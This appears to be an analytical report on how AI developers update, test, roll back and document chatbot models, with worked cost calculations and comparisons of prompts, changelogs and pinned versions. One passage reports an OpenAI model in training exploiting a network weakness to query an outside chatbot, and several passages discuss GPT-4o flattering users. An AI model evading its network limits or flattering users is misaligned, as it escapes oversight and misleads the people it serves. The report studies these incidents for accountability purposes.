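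In April 2026, Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model, and to continue its ablations, which remove parts of the prompt to measure their effect. It had also built tools that made prompt changes easier to review. It said more employees would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. Any change that might make the model less intelligent would also go through broader tests, a gradual rollout and a soak period, in which the change runs for a while before going further.

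These measures fit the failures well. Only broader tests exposed the harm from the length limit, and a longer trial with the original tests would probably have missed it again. However, the soak periods depend on engineers realizing that a change could affect intelligence. The caching change might not have qualified, since its designers expected it only to save time and money.

Anthropic does not appear to have published how many prompt changes have gone through the new tests or how many were blocked. It has not released another postmortem like the one in April, which is encouraging, but any later faults may have been smaller, or the company may have chosen not to describe them. xAI's promises are easier to judge because its July 2025 failure tested them within weeks.

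### Why rollback can be slow or incomplete

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Server capacity can also limit the speed of a rollback. Suppose a company runs a model on 1,000 servers, nearly all of them busy, and can take only 50 out of service at once. If each group needs an hour to load the old weights and pass a check, the whole rollback takes 20 hours. A full set of spare servers would make it almost immediate but double the number of machines.

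Stopping a model is faster than replacing it. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a weakness in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. This is useful when the model might otherwise escape, but a company whose customers depend on a chatbot also needs a replacement for it.

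Rolling back a model is harder when other software may depend on the new version. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code's harness for each model before release, and the length limit it wrote for Opus 4.7, a verbose model, also made Opus 4.6 worse. If engineers restored the old weights but kept the new harness, the old model would receive instructions meant for its successor. Anthropic now tells its developers to apply such changes only to the model they are meant for. Software on users' own computers is even harder to roll back. Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug in Claude Code version 2.1.101, but the fix could help only people who had installed that version.

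Old conversations can preserve a fault after the earlier weights are restored. If a chat contains a flattering model's claim that the user's business plan is brilliant, that claim will be in the restored model's context when the user returns to the chat, and the model may keep flattering them. Notes that the faulty model saved to memory about the user could have a similar effect in new chats.

Training data can carry a fault from one model to the next. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, inherited its predecessors' habit of mentioning goblins. Going back to an older model does not remove the faulty model's answers from the next model's training data. Developers therefore need to record which version produced each answer so they can exclude the bad ones from later training.

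A rollback also undoes the update's improvements. In the spreadsheet example, restoring the old version repairs seven tasks and breaks ten. Rolling back may still be right if any of the seven failures are dangerous.

### The cost of stricter checks

Checks use computing power and make users wait longer for improvements. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that its safety and security measures could catch up.

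Whether delaying an update is worthwhile depends partly on how often the delay prevents a fault. Suppose an update raises the success rate by three percentage points. Delaying it for an extra week of testing loses 3 × 7 = 21 point-days. A fault that lowers the success rate by 20 points for five days loses 100. On these numbers, the extra week is worthwhile if it prevents such a fault in more than about one update in five. However, this calculation treats all failures as equal, and improving a spreadsheet slightly does not offset the harm of encouraging someone to stop taking their medication.

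The most awkward drawback of these checks is that they can delay repairs, which are also updates. Claude Code's length limit was in place for four days. If Anthropic had applied a two-week soak period to its removal, the fault would have lasted 18 days.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, makes room for this problem in a proposal for a legal minimum wait. Developers would have to register each version of a powerful new model with an auditor and test it for at least ten days, perhaps eventually 90, before staff could use it for anything else. In an emergency, the auditor could let a developer use one named version early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a patched model could counter one that was already causing harm.

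Any exception to these checks for repairs can let new faults through, just as Anthropic's repair of a rounding error in August 2025 exposed a separate bug. A developer could reduce this risk by allowing immediate rollback to a version that has already worked in public, while still testing repairs with new code or weights. Even a rollback needs a quick check that the old version still works with the current harness.

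## Are frequent small updates safer than rare large ones?

A developer with twelve finished changes can release one a week for three months or release them all in one update. Releasing them one at a time generally makes a fault easier to trace and undo. It is much less clear whether this makes faults less common, because a small edit can have a large effect on a model and often gets less scrutiny.

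### The case for releasing early and often

If engineers change one line of a prompt and complaints start the next day, the engineers know where to look first and can undo the change without losing unrelated improvements. Small updates also get repairs to users sooner. If engineers finish one change a week and release everything in week 12, the average change waits five and a half weeks, and a repair finished in the first week waits eleven.

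OpenAI argues more broadly for "iterative deployment", which means releasing AI systems, learning from how people use them and improving the safeguards for the next ones. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this policy on the view that AI improves gradually. If each system resembles the last, the lessons carry over, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI previously expected a sudden leap to human-level AI, which it says is why it treated GPT-2 so cautiously in 2019, initially withholding the full model.

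Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes, but some of OpenAI's new systems could differ significantly from earlier ones (Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful behavior before a company has dealt with it. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accepted iterative deployment and pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps, sharing what it learned at each one. But he objected to the idea that a company should "just keep shipping" unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

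In 2026, OpenAI cited its long-running model as further support for the policy. Employees had found failures that the company's tests missed, and OpenAI concluded, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". OpenAI also found that improving the model's results on tests built from those failures made the model behave more safely in real use, though it published no figures. But only a limited group of employees had access to that model, and OpenAI monitored them. The company also learned about GPT-4o's flattery from real use, but only after it had released the update to everyone.

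### What software engineers have found

DORA, a long-running research program on how software teams work, is the best-known source of evidence for frequent releases. *DORA 2025* restates the program's early finding that the best teams could release hundreds of times a day and still have lower failure rates than others. But a team with a lower failure rate can still have more failures if it releases more often. A team that releases ten times a year with a 20% failure rate has two failures, while one that releases 100 times with a 10% rate has ten.

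RedMonk (2025) reports that the failure rate "consistently behaved like an outlier" among DORA's measures, and that DORA responded in 2024 by grouping the time needed to restore service with its measures of speed. This suggests that frequent releases go together with fast recovery more consistently than with a low failure rate.

Because DORA relies heavily on surveys, it is also hard to tell cause from effect. Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*, DORA's annual report, describes AI as magnifying the strengths of well-run organizations and the problems of struggling ones. Frequent releases may work the same way, since a team with excellent tests can safely release often.

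Researchers have also compared versions of the Firefox browser from before and after 2011, when Mozilla adopted a much shorter release cycle. According to *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017), one such comparison found that bugs did not increase significantly and repairs after release were faster, but people ran into bugs sooner after starting the program. *Towards Release Strategy Optimization for Apps in Google Play* (2017) adds that developers fixed a smaller proportion of the bugs under the short cycle, and concludes that direct evidence of better quality from shorter cycles was still lacking.

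Fixing a bug sooner did not always get the fix to users sooner. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) describes a study of 72,114 Firefox issue reports, in which developers fixed issues sooner under the short release cycle but took longer to integrate the fixes into a release. Anthropic had a similar delay in 2025, when it took two weeks to finish rolling out its fix for misrouted requests.

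### Three changes, eight combinations

Frequent updates make failures easy to trace only if the updates don't overlap. Suppose three teams are changing a programming assistant. One trims old messages from its memory, another shortens the notes it writes while working, and the third reduces how long it thinks. Each change can be on or off, so there are eight possible versions. If each team tests only its own change against the current product, the tests cover four of them, which are the current product and the three versions with a single change.

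| Memory trimmed | Notes shortened | Less thinking | Tasks solved | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 80% | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 79% | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | 79% | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | 79% | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | 70% | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | 78% | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 78% | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 69% | No |

In these invented figures, each change alone lowers performance by one percentage point, but all three together lower it by eleven, rather than the three the teams might expect. An assistant that has lost its old messages can still read its notes, and one with brief notes can look back at the old messages, but an assistant with only brief notes and no old messages has to guess.

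The teams could have caught this by adding one change at a time and testing each together with those already added. They could also have tested all three together, which would have revealed the 69% score but not its cause. To find the cause, they would need to remove each change in turn. Removing either the memory change or the note change brings the score back to 78%, while restoring the thinking time raises it only to 70%.

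Ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, too many for most developers to test thoroughly. But a developer can test the versions that users will get, which may include a rollback. If engineers undo the oldest of three changes, the remaining two may never have run together without it.

Something like this happened in Claude Code in spring 2026. By Anthropic's dates, users on the default settings went through five of the eight possible combinations of its three changes in under seven weeks. Anthropic also said the length limit did its damage "in combination with other prompt changes", but did not list them. The April 2025 GPT-4o update shows that bundling doesn't avoid the problem either, since OpenAI combined changes that had each looked good alone.

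### Lighter review and constant change

Developers have limited time for review and spend more of it on big releases. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it described its safety testing in public system cards for "big new launches". It reserved red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for its most advanced models and risky new products. The company did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Afterward, it listed among its lessons that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

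Frequent updates also burden users, even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot to draft letters to patients, and its staff take a day to check 200 sample letters after every update. Over three months, they would need twelve days to check weekly updates but one day to check a single update. If they skipped some of the weekly checks, a fault could reach a patient before they noticed it.

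### Two schedules compared

A rough calculation can show which assumptions matter most:

expected harm = chance of a fault × users exposed × time exposed × severity

Suppose each of the twelve changes has a 5% chance of containing a fault and reaches a million users, and a fault has a severity of 1 for each user on each day. A fault in a weekly update lasts two days. A fault in the single large update lasts five, because engineers first have to work out which change caused it. Adding up the twelve changes gives

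weekly updates: 12 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 1 = 1.2 million

single update: 12 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 × 5 × 1 = 3 million

The expected number of faults is 0.6 whether or not the work is split into small pieces. The weekly schedule does better here only because engineers repair each fault sooner. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Harm, weekly updates | Harm, single update | Less harmful |
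|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 3 million | Weekly |
| Lighter review raises the chance of a fault in each weekly change to 15% | 3.6 million | 3 million | Single |
| The single update reaches only 10% of users until engineers have repaired its faults | 1.2 million | 0.3 million | Single |
| Overlapping weekly updates make each fault last ten days | 6 million | 3 million | Single |
| Faults in the single update are three times as severe | 1.2 million | 9 million | Weekly |

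The weekly schedule loses its advantage if each change has more than a 12.5% chance of introducing a fault, or if a fault takes more than five days to repair. A repair that slow is realistic, since Anthropic took 15 days to fix the bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning.

Weekly updates can also start with 10% of users, which would reduce their harm to 0.12 million. But if engineers need two weeks to notice a subtle fault in such a trial, the next update will arrive before they have finished judging the last one. They would have to keep the trial groups separate or release updates less often.

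The formula leaves out interactions between changes, the effort of adapting to them and the value of getting improvements earlier. It also assumes that all harm ends when the fault does. A rollback two days later may not help someone who stopped taking a necessary medication because a chatbot praised the decision. When a fault can cause lasting harm like this, preventing its release matters more than fixing it quickly.

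### When is a change to a model small?

The software evidence applies best to the parts of an AI product that are ordinary software, such as the harness. Frequent releases should speed up repairs there, much as they do for a browser.

Assuming that a small change will have a small effect is less safe with a model than with ordinary software. A short piece of faulty code can bring down ordinary software, but engineers can often read the code and see which other parts use it. Retraining alters weights that the model uses for every kind of answer, which is probably how mentions of goblins spread beyond ChatGPT's Nerdy personality. Changing the instructions a model reads can also have wide effects, even though the weights stay the same. A 22-word instruction in Claude Code limited the length of messages, but it also made the model's code worse.

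Developers would do better to measure the size of an update by how many of the model's answers change in substance, beyond the usual variation between runs. By that measure, the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 was large and deserved a careful review, because it broke many answers even though the average score barely changed. The result depends on which tasks developers choose to test.

### Slowing the frontier

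When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for AI companies to slow down, he means how fast models become more capable, not how often companies update their products. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated that stopping or pausing AI development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

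In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

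Critics thought these steps were too small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since other research continues in the meantime. He was more positive about the 14-day wait. He predicted that if Anthropic kept it up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China.

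Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that one 14-day wait for each of six more generations of Claude would gain only 84 days before humans lost control. Häggström considers six generations an optimistic guess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to Anthropic's wider strategy of leading the industry to set a good example, because a leading company also pushes its rivals to go faster.

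None of this limits how often Anthropic can change Claude Code's prompt, default settings or servers. A delay in pretraining could lead to more updates. In the discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now use its computing power for post-training, as part of a normal cycle. There is no public evidence of this, but post-training was the stage at which OpenAI made GPT-4o flatter its users.

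Slower development could make updates larger or smaller, depending on what a company slows down. If its models improve more slowly and it keeps the same release dates, each new model will differ less from the last. If research continues at full speed and the company only delays releases, the next model will differ more from the old one, and lessons from the old one may be less useful.

The 14-day wait could help with ordinary regressions by giving staff time to find a fault before the new model helps build its successor. Two weeks may not be enough to find subtle faults, though. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI traced the source of the goblins.

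## Do published prompts, changelogs and fixed versions make developers accountable?

Developers control release checks and update schedules, and outsiders usually can't see how well these work. Published system prompts, changelogs that list a product's changes by date, and pinned versions give customers and researchers some information or control of their own. None of these three measures reliably covers reward signals or the serving stack, where several of the failures began.

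### Published prompts

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published their chatbots' system prompts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese companies published none. xAI's collection included text that the company added to API requests, while Anthropic's covered only its apps.

xAI's published prompts have not changed since that month. But SpaceXAI does publish the harness of its programming agent, Grok Build, so outside programmers can read that code. In principle they could spot a fault like the one that deleted Claude Code's reasoning, though Anthropic's own reviewers missed it.

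Anthropic still publishes prompts, but with large gaps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, and Claude uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions used in other chats, including all those with web search on.

Anthropic's published prompts also leave out some of Claude's instructions. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 does not mention the tool that lets Claude end an abusive conversation, yet Claude could describe detailed rules for using it. Claude told Willison that the software adds blocks of instructions depending on which features are on, and that these rules were in one of them. A chatbot can invent such explanations, but this one fits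 Anthropic's statement that it leaves some prompts unpublished. Anthropic also omits the descriptions of Claude's tools, which Willison considers arguably more important than the published prompts to people who want to get the most out of Claude. If Anthropic changed the search tool's description from "search when unsure" to "search only when asked", answers might become less accurate while the published prompt stayed the same.

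Software can also insert text into a prompt at run time. The Fable 5.1 prompt has a placeholder for the current date, which is harmless. But a developer could use a placeholder for a whole paragraph of instructions and rewrite that paragraph every day without changing the published template.

Even an incomplete prompt can be informative. Willison's software checks Anthropic's pages daily and shows which words have changed. It revealed a long new section against reproducing song lyrics, added within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. According to an AI-written summary of the same update, Anthropic had dropped rules against thanking users for reaching out and against inviting them to keep talking. After the trouble with GPT-4o, outsiders have good reason to ask why those rules were removed. Their removal doesn't show that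 Claude now encourages dependence, since training may have made them unnecessary.

An outsider can check a published prompt by asking the chatbot for its instructions in several new chats. Wording that is identical each time is less likely to be invented. The outsider can also send the published text through the API, which does not add the app's prompt, and compare the answers with the app's. A consistent difference would suggest that the published version is missing something, but the app's tools or settings could also cause it.

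### Changelogs

OpenAI's API *Changelog* contains a good example of a useful notice. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI reported that it had fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. OpenAI did not say how much worse the models had been, but it advised customers who used images to rerun their tests and retry any affected work.

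The entries for "chat-latest", a name API customers can use to get the newest model from ChatGPT, are much vaguer. On June 24, August 6 and October 7, OpenAI announced that it had updated the model behind the name but didn't describe how its behavior had changed. In May 2025, OpenAI had admitted that its release notes for GPT-4o didn't give enough information and promised to do better. That promise was about ChatGPT, which has separate release notes, so the API entries don't prove that OpenAI broke it. But nobody could have learned about the flattery from an entry like these.

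Google sometimes gives more detail. When it replaced its Antigravity agent in September 2026, it listed the old and new commands side by side, though customers had only 18 days before the old version went offline. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google also warned in December that the successor to Gemini 4 Argon may think longer on complex tasks, which can make responses slower and more expensive.

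A developer can describe only the effects it knows about. An honest changelog entry for Claude Code's caching change would have mentioned only faster and cheaper sessions, because the engineers didn't know that the code also kept deleting Claude's reasoning.

Outsiders can check a changelog by testing a service regularly and asking about any sudden change that has no matching entry. But companies are removing the token probabilities and temperature settings that the cheapest tests rely on. GPT-6 Astra does not return probabilities or accept a custom temperature. Anthropic removed the temperature, top-p and top-k settings from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*, and Google deprecated the same three settings in July. Anthropic says such settings no longer apply to its current models, and there is no sign that any of the companies wanted to prevent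 audits. But outsiders now have to compare larger samples of ordinary answers, which costs more.

### Fixed versions

In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a pinned model version, but it may change the router, the safety classifiers and the software that chooses each token. It says an infrastructure update is "the most likely cause" if a customer notices unexpected differences. In 2025, for example, customers who had pinned Sonnet 4 still had requests misrouted and received corrupted text.

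Model names can also mislead customers about whether they are using a fixed version. Anthropic's "claude-sonnet-4-6" has no date but always refers to the same model, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias for the newest version of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic typically moved such aliases within a week of a new release. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a name ending in "latest". It says its stable models "usually don't change". According to Glama's *Release Notes*, a third-party copy of xAI's documentation, a plain Grok name refers to the latest stable version and a dated name to a specific release.

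| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts published | One version of the core prompt | None as of Nov. 2025 | None as of Nov. 2025 | Last updated Nov. 18, 2025 |
| Names that move to newer models | Short names of models before 4.6 | chat-latest | Names ending in "latest" | Plain names and names ending in "latest" |
| Minimum notice before retirement | 60 days | 6 months, or 3 for specialized models; previews may get 2 weeks | 2 weeks for previews | None stated in its May 2026 notice |
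| Requests to a retired name | Fail | Fail | Fail or go to a newer model | Go to a newer model |

xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* told customers that they didn't need to change their code, because requests to retired models would go to newer ones. Suppose an insurer had tested "grok-4-0709", a dated version, for sorting claims. From May 15, Grok 4.3 would answer its requests, with low reasoning effort and at a new price. The insurer's program would keep running and requesting the old name, so an employee who had missed the notice might never learn that a different model was sorting the claims. An error message would have interrupted the work, but it would also have alerted the insurer to the change.

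Google does the same with some models. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, with an introductory price due to last until December 31. On October 8, 56 days later, it began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. At that pace, a customer would have to test a replacement six or seven times a year. In September, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available "until further notice". Google gave that notice for two of them on November 2, and since December 1 it has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Google's separate cloud platform, requests for retired models typically return an error, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*.

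Developers don't always give the notice they promise. Google announced the end of Gemini 3 Pro Preview in its changelog only 11 days in advance. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster retirement. Yet on October 14, 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the API on January 14, three months later. It gave no reason for the shorter notice.

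Anthropic's earlier, undated policy, *Model Deprecations*, guaranteed at least six months' notice before a model was retired, and Claude Opus 3 got about that much in 2025. Anthropic now promises 60 days, and its notices since August 2025 have ranged from 60 to 114 days.

### What each measure would have done

The table assumes that a pinned version fixes only the weights.

| Incident | Published prompt | Changelog | Pinned version |
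|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT nonsense, February 2024 | No help | Could report the fault only after discovery | No protection |
| Grok, February and May 2025 | Would reveal the edit if it matched the running prompt | Unlikely to list an unauthorized edit | No protection |
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | Would reveal the "vibe" instruction, not the reward | Would reveal the update, not the flattery | Would have protected users if ChatGPT had offered one |
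| Grok, July 2025 | Would help only if it included text added by other code | Might list the code update | No protection |
| GPT-5 router outage, August 2025 | No help | Could report the fault only after discovery | Would protect users who could bypass the router |
| Claude's three bugs, 2025 | No help | Might list server changes, not the bugs | No protection |
| ChatGPT goblins | Would reveal the Nerdy instructions, not the reward | Could report the habit only after discovery | Would protect users until the older model's retirement |
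| Claude Code, lower effort | No help | Would reveal the change | No protection |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | No help | Might list the caching change, not the bug | No protection |
| Claude Code, length limit | Would reveal the limit if Anthropic published this prompt | Might list the new limit | No protection |

People can also read an instruction without knowing what it does. Anthropic's engineers thought Claude Code's length limit was sensible, and anyone else who read it might have agreed. Companies that called the API from their own software already had the best protection against the three Claude Code faults, because their harness was separate.

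### Stronger evidence

A developer could publish prompts automatically from the code that assembles them, including tool descriptions and any text that depends on the user's settings. For text that varies between users, the developer could run a standard test conversation with a fixed date and publish everything the model receives before the first message. This would have revealed Grok's old instructions in July 2025.

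Signed records could show when a system changed without revealing all of its contents. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one letter of the file changes. With each release, the developer would publish hashes of the prompt, harness, weights and serving settings, along with the time and a digital signature. If each entry also contained the hash of the previous one, the developer couldn't quietly rewrite an old entry. On the night of July 7, the hash of Grok's official prompt file might have stayed the same while the hash of the assembled instructions changed, and outsiders would then have known that something else was adding text.

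A digital signature proves who made a record and that nobody has altered it since, but a company could sign a false record. To rule that out, an auditor would need to inspect the servers or use chips that can report which software they have loaded. A new hash for the weights shows only that the model changed, not how its behavior changed. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering would have produced a new hash, but so would an update that made it less flattering.

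Independent tests are therefore still necessary. An outside group could run the same tasks through the public product before and after each recorded change, using accounts that the developer can't recognize, and compare the results to see whether the change did any harm. Developers could help by giving approved auditors the token probabilities and temperature settings that ordinary customers no longer get.

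### Security, secrecy and cost

Users already extract system prompts from chatbots. *System Prompts Leaks*, an online collection, includes prompts for GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2. Developers can object that publishing prompts shows attackers which rules to get around. Secrecy may delay attackers a little, but it also leaves everyone else without a reliable copy. The objection is stronger for safety classifiers, since users can't extract their details by asking the model. Developers could leave those details out of what they publish and mark the omission.

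Prompts and reward designs are also trade secrets. Secrecy is easier to justify for reward designs, which might help a competitor train a better model, than for prompts, which leak anyway. A developer could show its reward designs to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Companies may worry more about lawsuits, since lawyers have already used Grok's published prompts against xAI. That gives developers a reason to publish less, although xAI's last prompt update came before the images that led to the case.

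The cost of keeping old models available is a serious objection. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that this forces users to switch and deprives researchers of models they were studying. Suppose one copy of a model needs 16 chips and a company runs two copies of each model in case one fails. Ten old models would occupy 320 chips even if hardly anyone used them. But for research, the ten could take turns on the same 32 chips, with each available three days a month. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make past models available again, and OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown.

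Freezing a model and all its surrounding software would also preserve faults. If OpenAI had promised never to change the software around GPT-6 Sol, it could not have fixed the image bug. It makes more sense to repair such bugs for everyone, announce the repair, and give a new name to any model with changed weights.

### What the law requires

Laws in force in 2026 require some documentation of model changes, but they seem to require little public notice of the kinds of change that caused these failures. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date. Regulators can request this documentation, but ordinary users have no right to see it. Companies that build on a model are entitled to a separate set of information. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them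 in August 2026.

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models describe a model's intended behavior and provide its system prompt, according to a measure quoted by the Future of Life Institute. All four companies signed this part of the code in 2025. But they send these reports to the EU's AI Office, so the public may never see the prompts.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one. The act does not define that phrase. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update was fairly subtle, so a company releasing a similar update today might decide that it didn't need to publish a report. A new system prompt or server setting seems even less likely to count.

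The EU's Digital Content Directive, a 2019 consumer law, comes closest to requiring companies to warn users. If a company deliberately changes a digital service and the change makes it more than slightly worse for a consumer, the company must explain the change in advance and let the consumer cancel. Consumers lose the right to cancel if they can keep the unmodified service at no extra cost, which gives companies a reason to offer old versions. The directive could plausibly apply to a chatbot subscription. But a company can't announce a bug it doesn't know about, and a programmer who uses Claude Code for work would probably not count as a consumer.
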